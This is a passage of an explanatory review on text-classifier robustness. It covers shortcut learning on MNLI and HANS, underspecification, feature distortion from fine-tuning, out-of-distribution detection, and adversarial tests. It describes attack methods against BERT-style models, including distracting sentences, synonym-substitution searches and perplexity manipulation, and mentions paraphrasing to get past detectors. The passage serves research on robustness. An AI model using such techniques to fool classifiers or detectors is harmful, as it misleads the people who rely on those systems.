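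Training on MNLI rarely penalizes a model for using these rules. Of the 392,702 pairs in the training set, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can get them right with another shortcut, treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction. The 261 pairs are less than 0.1% of the training set. If such pairs are about as rare in the test set, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

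To test whether BERT or its training data caused the failure, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS and 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% on MNLI before. It could therefore learn the better rule without losing accuracy, but it had not learned it from MNLI alone.

The added pairs also created a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left out the pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT scored 0% on these, probably because the passive premises in the added data were usually labelled non-entailment.

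### When the data do not settle the rule

In the two-cue example, the most accurate rule for the training source uses the shortcut, so a classifier that avoids the shortcut must lose some accuracy on that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

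HANS shows a different problem, because a rule that doesn't use the shortcut does just as well on MNLI. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with equally good in-distribution scores. Which rule the classifier learns can then depend on chance, because the training data don't determine it.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

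McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are about equally low, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that supports this explanation. The runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them.

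On pairs where the other two heuristics fail, however, the runs differed much less. None of the 100 scored above 14% for the subsequence heuristic or above 24% for the constituent heuristic. BERT can learn a better rule, though none of these runs learned it from MNLI alone. The model retrained with HANS-like pairs got these cases right without losing accuracy on MNLI.

In-distribution scores were a poor guide to which runs did well on stress tests in an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. They fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained larger BERT models 20 times, producing 100 models. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also weak for most of the other stress tests, though it reached about 0.4 for text with spelling errors. The results also depended on which pretrained model a run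 started from, even though the five differed only in their random seed.

Small differences in test scores may not mean much even on the original source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The runs that scored in the top 15% on the validation set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. Most of the variation between runs came from the limited number of test examples. For the large BERT, the real differences between runs were about ten times as large.

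An OOD score from a single run therefore measures one set of weights, and is weak evidence about the architecture or training method unless other runs give similar results.

### Finding shortcuts and testing whether a model uses them

The hypothesis-only test and HANS both required researchers to guess where the shortcuts were. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search in *UNMASK*. They give a large language model training examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates. They removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172, and selected ten that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data.

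A pattern can predict the label in the data without affecting a trained classifier. To test for an effect, Ravuru and Srivastava have OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and a second language model checks the rewrites. They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

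By this test, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Reducing the word overlap between the sentences lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, a premise with "always" or "every" and a hypothesis with "never" or "no", failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern. But this pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and they report an average drop of 7.4 points for it, well above the threshold, so it may have failed only because there were too few examples.

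RoBERTa relied less on some of the shortcuts, scoring 74% on HANS compared with 52% for BERT. It had no such advantage on the Civil Comments data, where its accuracy in the worst identity group was 56%, below BERT's 59%. Better pretraining can evidently weaken one shortcut without weakening another.

Six of the ten patterns that the method found in Civil Comments contained identity terms, although it had no information about which identities a comment mentioned. In BERT, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 49 points. This overstates the effect of the terms themselves, because if a comment contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together, and an insult may have disappeared along with the identity term. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT. One of those nine was the use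 of insults such as "idiot", which is a reasonable sign of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts.

For sentiment, the method found only words of praise and criticism, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words are what the task measures. The rewritten review also has to keep its original sentiment, so it usually expresses the same opinion in other words. The result is weak evidence about whether sentiment classifiers rely on other shortcuts, such as directors' names.

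Shortcuts found this way can guide retraining. Other remedies, such as invariant training and generative classifiers, don't require anyone to identify the shortcut first. UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, such as particular words, sentence lengths or the overlap between two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the shortcuts it misses, and these are the most likely to matter for a detector of machine-written text.

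## What does fine-tuning do to the features of a pretrained model?

A classifier can also fail on new text because fine-tuning distorts its pretrained features, which can happen even when the training data contains no shortcuts. Pretraining gives an encoder features that suit many kinds of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them using examples of one kind. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argued that this changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. The classification head adapts to the changed features and then fits the unfamiliar inputs badly. A linear probe avoids the problem because it trains only the head.

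### How the distortion arises

To keep the mathematics manageable, Kumar and colleagues studied a model in which both parts are linear. It turns an input vector x into features Bx, and the head v turns these into a single output, v · Bx. Training minimises the squared error. If the output for a training example x falls short of its target by e, a training step changes the features of any other input u in proportion to

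e (x · u) v

Suppose each entry of the input counts how often one word occurs. If two texts have no word in common, x · u is zero, and training on one does not change the features of the other. But it does change the head, which both texts share.

A two-word example shows the consequence. Suppose a review's true score is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the number of times "gripping" and "durable" occur in it. The model has a single feature, whose pretrained weights B = (1, 1) are exactly right, and the head starts at v = 0. The only training example is a book review that contains "gripping" once and doesn't contain "durable", so x = (1, 0) and y = 1.

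A linear probe keeps B fixed and raises v to 1. Its output is then x₁ + x₂, which is correct for every review.

Fine-tuning changes v and B₁ together, while B₂ stays at 1 because "durable" does not occur in the training example. With infinitely small training steps, known as gradient flow, the two numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)B₁

dB₁/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by B₁ makes their right-hand sides equal. So v² and B₁² grow at the same rate, and v² − B₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when the output for the book review is correct, which means vB₁ = 1. The only positive numbers that meet both conditions are B₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.

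The fine-tuned model gives "gripping" the correct score, since 1.27 × 0.79 = 1. For a review with "durable", x = (0, 1), the output is 0.79 instead of 1. Fine-tuning has strengthened the feature for the familiar word, so the head can fit that word with a smaller weight, which is too small for the unfamiliar word. Stopping the training earlier would not help, because the output for "durable" always equals v, which rises from 0 to only 0.79.

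The size of the error depends on the head's initial value. If v starts at 0.5, the same calculation ends with an output of 0.83 for "durable". If v starts at 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. This is the reasoning behind training a probe before fine-tuning.

This result also depends on the pretrained features being right. If B had started at (1, 1.5), the probe would have scored "durable" at 1.5 and fine-tuning would have scored it at 1.18, so the distortion would have cancelled part of the original mistake. Fine-tuning does better still if the training data include a review with "durable". The probe can adjust only v, so it cannot fit both words when their weights are 1 and 1.5, whereas fine-tuning can correct each weight separately. This is why fine-tuning usually does better on in-distribution text.

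Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear models with many inputs and features. In directions that the training data do not cover, the features keep their pretrained values, so the model can be accurate there only if the head comes close to the ideal one. A head that starts at zero or at random values has to change a lot to get there, and the link between v and B then forces large changes in the features of familiar inputs. The model therefore makes errors on some inputs throughout training. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of the probe's OOD error to that of fine-tuning approaches zero. The theorem guarantees an error in some uncovered direction, but an error in every such direction is only a conjecture.

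### The evidence from images

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten distribution shifts. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning scored 85% in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution (OOD), while linear probing scored 83% and 66%. Using the OOD test data to choose when to stop fine-tuning gave it an unfair advantage, but raised its OOD average only to 61%.

The probe's lead varied widely across the ten shifts. It led by 18 to 24 points on three of them, which account for most of its average lead, and by only 3 to 6 points on five others. The largest lead came when models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Fine-tuning did better on the remaining two shifts, whose designers had built the new test sets to closely resemble the original ones. It also did better when the researchers repeated one of the tests with a weaker pretrained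 model. Both exceptions are consistent with the theory, which assumes good features and a large shift.

Direct measurements of the features support the linear model's prediction less strongly. In one dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far as the in-distribution ones. In the linear model, features do not move at all in directions that the fine-tuning data does not cover. A real network uses the same weights for nearly every input, so fine-tuning affects every input to some extent.

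All ten datasets consisted of images, so these results do not show how large the effect is in text classifiers.

### Does the theory hold for text?

*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compares probes and fine-tuning on tweets, using GPT-2. One part of the dataset, Sentiment140, contains 1.6 million tweets labelled according to their emoticons, so a tweet with a smile counts as positive. The other part contains 359 tweets on chosen subjects, labelled by hand.

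The main result is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because only the fine-tuned model faced a distribution shift. That model, a GPT-2 trained on 20,000 emoticon tweets, scored 84.1% on the hand-labelled tweets. A linear probe scored 86.3%, but it was trained on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets and tested on the other 59.

An appendix gives the fair comparison, in which both models learn from emoticon tweets:

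| Method | Accuracy on emoticon tweets | Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Here fine-tuning scores 5 points higher on the new source, whereas it scored lower on most of the image datasets. Both methods also score higher on the new source than on the old one, probably because emoticons are unreliable labels. For example, the dataset labels one tweet that begins with "Congrats!!" as negative.

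Another experiment tests more directly for distortion. Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on emoticon tweets, discarded the head and trained a new one on the 300 hand-labelled tweets. The new head scored 84.7%, compared with 86.3% for a probe on the original features. One would expect such a drop if fine-tuning had damaged the features, but the difference is barely larger than its standard error.

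These results don't refute the theory, which applies when the pretrained features are good and the distribution shift is large. Neither condition clearly holds here. GPT-2's features are mediocre for this task, and the shift may be small because both parts of the dataset are tweets labelled for sentiment. But the theory includes no practical way to decide in advance whether features are good enough or a shift is large enough, so it is hard to say which text classifiers it covers.

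Probes also trail fine-tuning by more on text than on the images, where the in-distribution gap was about 2 points. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), a study of classifiers built on frozen encoders, a linear probe scored 87.9% on the film-review sentences of SST-2, compared with 94.2% for fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on a dataset of news topics, at 91.1% against 92.9%. It was largest in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023), where a probe on RoBERTa sorted newsgroup posts by subject with 61% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 86%. A probe with a 25-point deficit would have to lose far less accuracy than fine-tuning under shift to outperform it.

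Part of this deficit comes from the simple linear head, and freezing the encoder does not always cause a deficit. The method in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* also freezes the encoder but uses classifiers written by a language model, and it scored 95.3% on SST-2.

Unchanged features don't guarantee good results on new text, either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on the internal states of Google's Gemini model performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Like any other classifier, a probe can also learn shortcuts.

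The best support for the mechanism in text classifiers comes from *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024). The paper extends the analysis to networks such as RoBERTa by treating the model as approximately linear in its weights for small changes. Under this approximation, training on one text changes the features of another to the extent that both texts' features depend on the same weights. In the purely linear model, this overlap reduces to x · u, as before.

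Tomihari and Sato's analysis also shows that a small head causes large changes in the features because the head multiplies them, so when its weights are small, the features have to change a lot to change the output. On a small NLI dataset, the size of RoBERTa's head was 0.95 before fine-tuning and 0.96 after it, which suggests that most of the adaptation happened in the encoder. Training a probe on the same data raised the size of the head to 24.8. Fine-tuning from that larger head changed the features less, and Tomihari and Sato report better accuracy than with ordinary fine-tuning, both in-distribution and OOD.

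This supports the claim that ordinary fine-tuning changes a text encoder more than necessary. It does not show that a probe alone would beat fine-tuning on new text, and the one like-for-like comparison above favors fine-tuning.

### How to recognise unfamiliar text

Changed features can affect novelty detection as well as accuracy. A classifier that is unreliable on unfamiliar text would do less harm if it could flag such text and leave the decision to a person. This requires a score for how familiar a text is and a threshold below which the system flags it. Three kinds of score are common.

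A confidence-based score is the probability that a classifier assigns to its most probable label. A low score, such as 0.55 for "positive" from a sentiment classifier, may mean that the text is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues used this score in their early tests of pretrained models. Older models without pretraining were often more confident on text from unrelated datasets than on the film reviews they had been trained to classify. BERT and RoBERTa separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than chance, but their confidence scores for the two still overlapped.

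Fine-tuned classifiers tend to be overconfident. In one of Tomihari and Sato's tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa's probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, even on in-distribution text. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, reduced this to 5 points. But with two classes, it does not change how texts rank by confidence, so it cannot help separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

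A density-based score instead comes from a language model that has learned the distribution of the training texts without using their labels. It is usually based on perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in a text.

Distance-based scores use the encoder's features. The Mahalanobis distance compares a text's feature vector z with the average vector μ of each class:

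D(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features of the training texts vary around their class averages. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the variance is 4, but 16 where the variance is 0.25. A text is unfamiliar if it lies far from every class by this measure. A simpler measure is the distance to the text's k-th nearest neighbour among the training texts. Both can use the features of either the pretrained or the fine-tuned encoder.

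### Why confidence misses a change of style

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains why confidence is a poor guide to changes in background features, the features that have the same distribution in every class. Let s stand for the semantic features of a text and b for the background ones, and assume that the two are independent. Then

P(y|s, b) = P(s|y) P(b) P(y) / (P(s) P(b)) = P(s|y) P(y) / P(s)

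The background features cancel out, so a classifier that has learned the correct probabilities will be just as confident about a glowing restaurant review as about a glowing film review.

For a RoBERTa classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp reviews, the confidence score detected out-of-distribution (OOD) texts with an AUROC of only 0.58, while perplexity under a version of GPT-2 adapted to SST-2 reached 0.99. AUROC here is the probability that a method rates a random in-distribution text as more familiar than a random OOD one. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 pairs of sentiment or NLI datasets. Confidence did better when the new texts belonged to news categories missing from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60 for perplexity.

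The classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews was 94.4%, slightly higher than on SST-2, so its confidence there was justified and the low score was not really a failure of the classifier. A shortcut that makes a classifier confident and wrong is more worrying. On HANS, a test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, the confidence of a classifier trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than chance.

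### Fine-tuning helps with new classes and hurts with new styles

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared all three kinds of score on eight pairs of datasets. In four pairs, the style or source changed but the classes stayed the same. For example, a classifier trained on SST-2 was given longer reviews from IMDB. In the other four, the new texts came from the same dataset but belonged to classes the classifier had never seen.

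The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each method missed when its threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Random guessing would miss 95%.

| Score | Model | New styles missed | New classes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Perplexity | GPT-2 adapted to the training texts | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Pretrained RoBERTa | 29.9% | 70.7% |
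| Mahalanobis distance | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.0% | 33.9% |

Fine-tuning halved the share of missed new classes and nearly tripled the share of missed new styles. In the most extreme case, the shift from SST-2 to IMDB, the distance score missed 0.01% of the new reviews with pretrained features and 91% with fine-tuned ones.

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general information about a text that the task does not require. They tested this during fine-tuning on SST-2 by training small classifiers on the features to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both predictions and novelty detection became less accurate, while sentiment accuracy rose.

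Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, so they also tried to preserve the pretrained features. Training a probe before fine-tuning reduced the share of missed new styles from 81% to 60%, about two fifths of the way back to the result with pretrained features. But it also raised the share of missed new classes from 34% to 42%. Distorted features therefore seem to explain a good part of the loss, though none of the three methods they tried preserved the features well enough to prevent it entirely.

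### How good are untuned models?

Uppaal and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They used newsgroup posts as the familiar text and seven other datasets, including film reviews, photo captions and news headlines, as the unfamiliar text. With features from RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on six of the seven datasets and 0.99 on the other. After standard fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to 0.95–0.98, and the method missed 9% to 29% of the unfamiliar texts.

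When they instead split one collection of news stories into familiar and unfamiliar categories, the result reversed. The untuned model had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.88. Fine-tuning made less difference to the nearest-neighbour score, whose AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.93.

The arrangement of the features explains both findings. An untuned model places all texts from one source close together, whatever their class. For the newsgroup posts, the average vectors of different subjects were only about 1.5 degrees apart. Text from another source forms a separate cluster and is easy to recognise, but text on a new subject from the same source lands among the existing subjects. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the class averages were about 90 degrees apart. Text on a new subject is then more likely to fall between the clusters, but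 so is text from another source, which was much further away before fine-tuning.

More fine-tuning further weakens the model's ability to recognise text from outside the fine-tuning data. In a variant that continued pretraining on the newsgroup posts before fine-tuning, accuracy on the posts rose from 81% after one pass to about 86% after ten, while the AUROC for recognising text from an NLI dataset fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

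Detection is near perfect on these datasets, as the paper's title says, but not for every change of source. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a system that treated tweets as familiar missed 44% of the Wikipedia comments, even with untuned features. When the two sources were swapped, it missed 74% of the tweets. The easy pairs may be easy largely because their texts differ in simple ways, such as length. SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230, so a program that only counted words could tell most of them apart.

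The results also depend on the model. With the larger version of RoBERTa, untuned features missed 59% of new styles, twice as many as with the smaller version. Fine-tuning still raised the figure to 83%.

### Combining the two sets of features

Developers rarely know which kind of unfamiliar text will arrive, so Chen and colleagues proposed using both encoders. Their method, GNOME, computes the Mahalanobis distance once with pretrained features and once with fine-tuned features, puts both distances on the same scale and averages them. It missed 37% of texts in new styles and 36% of texts from new classes, close to the better encoder in each case. GNOME has to run two models on every text instead of one.

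Novelty detection with large language models can combine two models in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes a score that compares the probability of a text under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the original one:

log P_fine-tuned(x) − log P_pretrained(x)

Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that fine-tuning large language models on in-distribution text can improve novelty detection. The score compares a text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. A sentence full of rare names is improbable under both models, so its rarity largely cancels out, and the score is high only if fine-tuning has made the text more probable. This does not contradict the results for RoBERTa, because the comparison keeps the original model and uses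 the fine-tuned one only to measure what has changed.

### When is an alarm useful?

Detecting that a text is unfamiliar to a classifier does not show whether the classifier is wrong about it. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 was right about 92% of IMDB reviews. Withholding its answer on every review would prevent 8 errors per 100 reviews but discard 92 correct answers. Detecting unfamiliar text would be much more useful for a natural language inference classifier in the same study, which lost 23 points of accuracy on a new source.

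Insensitivity to style is partly useful in a sentiment classifier, and some of the information that fine-tuning removes may be information that would make its predictions worse. A detector of machine-written text needs information about style, and its confident errors can lead to false accusations.

Someone could also manipulate a text's perplexity by adding repeated phrases, which are highly predictable to language models. When researchers added "and true is true" five times to the premises of MNLI examples, the AUROC of the perplexity score fell to 0.20, far below chance, because the altered texts had lower perplexity than the originals.

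## What do adversarial tests show that natural shifts do not?

Tests on natural shifts measure a classifier's average performance on texts from a new source. Adversarial tests use texts that someone has chosen or altered to make the classifier fail. These texts are usually similar to ordinary ones, and the aim is to find the classifier's worst result among such texts. Adversarial tests can reveal errors that would rarely appear in a random sample, but they don't show how often those errors would occur in normal use.

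### Average case and worst case

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a classifier f on a text x with correct label y. For a natural shift, researchers take the average over texts from the new source Q:

average over (x, y) from Q of ℓ(f(x), y)

An adversarial test typically keeps the original source P but replaces each text with the most harmful member of a set N(x) of permitted variants:

average over (x, y) from P of [max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

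A classifier's accuracy on a random variant of a text can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst one. Suppose each text has 50 permitted variants, and the classifier has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong. Its accuracy on a random variant is 98%, but it gets all 50 right for only about 36% of texts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). An adversary who can try every variant therefore reduces its accuracy to about 36%.

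The result means little unless the variants are fair. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, require that a human would still accept the original answer and that the altered text stay close to the original.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a passage from Wikipedia. They ended each passage with an added sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. One question was about the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of an invented quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model then changed its correct answer to the invented quarterback's name.

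The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the test used, for each question, whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most. With one sentence picked at random, the average fell to 46.6, so about three quarters of the loss occurred without searching for the sentence that most hurt each model.

Human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence and to 79.5 in the worst-case version. The worst-case score exaggerates how much the sentences misled people, because it counts the worst of several attempts and anyone may make an occasional mistake. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for humans.

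All sixteen models are older than BERT, so the scores are weak evidence about later systems. But the test showed that the models relied heavily on matching words, a shortcut that works on most ordinary passages.

### Replacing words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The table shows BERT's accuracy on three tasks. In the middle column, the program replaced the same share of words but picked them at random.

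| Task | Original text | Random words replaced | Searched words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

The search causes most of the damage. Even the middle column overstates the effect of ordinary rewording, because the program still searched for a harmful replacement for each word it picked.

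Many of the altered texts also exploit weaknesses specific to one model. Jin and colleagues gave two older classifiers altered film reviews that had fooled BERT, and the classifiers still labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether the altered texts keep their meaning. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the inference examples. However, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust!* and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning.

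These results are compatible because Jin and colleagues asked people about whole sentences, while Hauser and colleagues asked about individual substitutions. One of Jin and colleagues' examples changes "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". A reader can still guess the right label, but the sentence no longer makes sense. Hauser and colleagues argue that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest, and that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding it bad text.

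### People against a model

Human writers can avoid such nonsense. To build the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked the label of each example that had fooled the model.

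The researchers repeated this for three rounds, each time against a stronger model. A RoBERTa model trained on the standard datasets SNLI and MNLI scored 92.6% and 90.8% on them. On the three rounds of ANLI it scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1%, where guessing would score 33%.

The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model used in that round, so a score below chance does not mean that a model is worse than random guessing at the task in general. If the round used a single model, as the first did, that model scores zero by design. The share of all attempts that produced a confirmed error is a better measure of how easy the models were to fool. It was 18% in the first round and about 8% in the second, so people could find errors without training, but most of their attempts failed.

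### Small edits that change the label

Contrast sets test for the opposite mistake, in which a classifier keeps its answer when the answer should change. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to test examples from ten datasets. Most edits changed the correct label. One expert made a negative film review positive by calling the jokes "hilarious" and saying that the film created a deep connection with its audience.

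The experts did not choose edits based on whether the edits fooled a model, and the authors do not regard contrast sets as adversarial examples. The table compares models and humans on the four datasets where the authors measured both. Scores are accuracies for the first two datasets, F1 for Quoref and the share of exactly correct answers for ROPES.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Humans, original | Humans, edited |
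|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The human scores help show whether a model does worse because of its own weakness or because the texts are harder. On IMDb, people did almost equally well on both versions, while BERT's score fell by nearly 10 points.

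Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. For IMDb, it was 77.8%. If errors on the two versions were unrelated, we would expect 79% (0.938 × 0.842), so consistency is lower than the accuracy on either version mostly because it requires two correct answers.

Some edits uncover weaknesses that a random test set would probably miss. In one test, a grammar parser had to identify what a phrase attaches to in pairs such as "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". It got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, although the same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test. A model that passes a contrast set, which is built from such edits, may still fail on edits that nobody tried.

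### Do these failures matter in use?

Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their tests, arguing that such examples often have little to do with real-world performance. Li and colleagues count them as a distribution shift because, they reason, the altered texts form a new distribution around the original one.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since altered texts can be a distribution shift and still be rare. Li and colleagues concede that such texts may be rare or unnatural, and that some alterations change the correct label. In their view, rare inputs still matter when errors have serious consequences, when inputs can't be foreseen or when someone has a motive to look for failures. They cite a case in which police arrested a man after Facebook's translation system turned his Arabic "good morning", which nobody had designed to fool the system, into "attack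 it".

How much a worst-case score matters therefore depends largely on who chooses the texts. A shop that sorts product reviews has little reason to worry about synonyms chosen to cause errors, because its customers aren't trying to fool the classifier. Spammers do try to fool spam filters, and some people paraphrase machine-written text to get it past detectors. Published attacks may still overstate the danger to these systems. Jin and colleagues' program queried BERT's probabilities an average of 166 times per film-review sentence, which few users of a detector could do.

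### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

A classifier that resists adversarial changes does not necessarily do well on new sources. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of changing the training data for a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. Adding a second dataset improved both the average score on ten diagnostic tests and resistance to adversarial changes. Filtering out the 90% of examples that were easiest for simple classifiers raised the diagnostic average from 61.7% to 65.8%, the best result, but reduced accuracy on all six kinds of altered text.

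The diagnostic tests are not new sources of text, although the result looks like a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The whole gain from filtering came from the three parts of HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts, while the other seven scores fell very slightly on average. In question answering, Gokhale and colleagues found that filtering reduced accuracy on new sources as well.

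Evidence on large language models is even weaker. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested three models on two adversarial benchmarks and two datasets they assumed to be out-of-distribution, product reviews and medical diagnoses. They also tried two prompting methods meant to make the models more robust. The correlation between adversarial and out-of-distribution scores was roughly neutral for Llama-2-7B, negative for Llama-2-13B and positive for Mixtral.

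One prompting method, which has the model inspect and clean its input first, illustrates the difference. With Llama-2-13B, it reduced accuracy on film reviews with adversarially altered instructions from 77% to 58%, but raised accuracy on the product reviews from 76% to 81%. With Mixtral, both scores rose. Each relation is based on only three or four scores per benchmark, and Yang and colleagues call for more tests before drawing a conclusion. The study also compares prompting methods within each model, so it doesn't show whether models that resist attacks better also handle new sources better.

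*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) made a larger comparison, using image classifiers. It first reproduced an earlier result with a similarly narrow group of models, finding a correlation of 0.69 between adversarial and OOD robustness. In a broad and varied collection of models, it found no significant correlation (p = 0.15). The apparent link may therefore depend on which models researchers compare, though the same figures may not hold for text.

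Kumar and Mishra describe robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to natural shifts as separate but overlapping properties, which fits these results. Reducing a classifier's reliance on a shortcut could improve both. But a defence against misspellings would do little for a classifier that was never trained on legal contracts and now has to classify them, so developers need to test for each property separately.

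### What does adversarial training buy?

Adversarial training takes examples that fooled a model and adds them, correctly labelled, to its training data. It tends to help against examples of the same kind. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on altered texts and attacked it again, its accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Hauser and colleagues report much better protection from training on data resembling the attacks and adding a processing step after training, which together brought the attacks' success rate below 5%.

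Protection against one attack can be very narrow. Jia and Liang retrained a reading model on passages with distracting sentences, and its F1 score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 before retraining. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen in training.

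ANLI shows the same pattern with more varied examples. A BERT model scored 28.8% on the third round after standard training, 33.4% after also training on the first two rounds, and 46.1% after adding third-round examples. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples from the third round.

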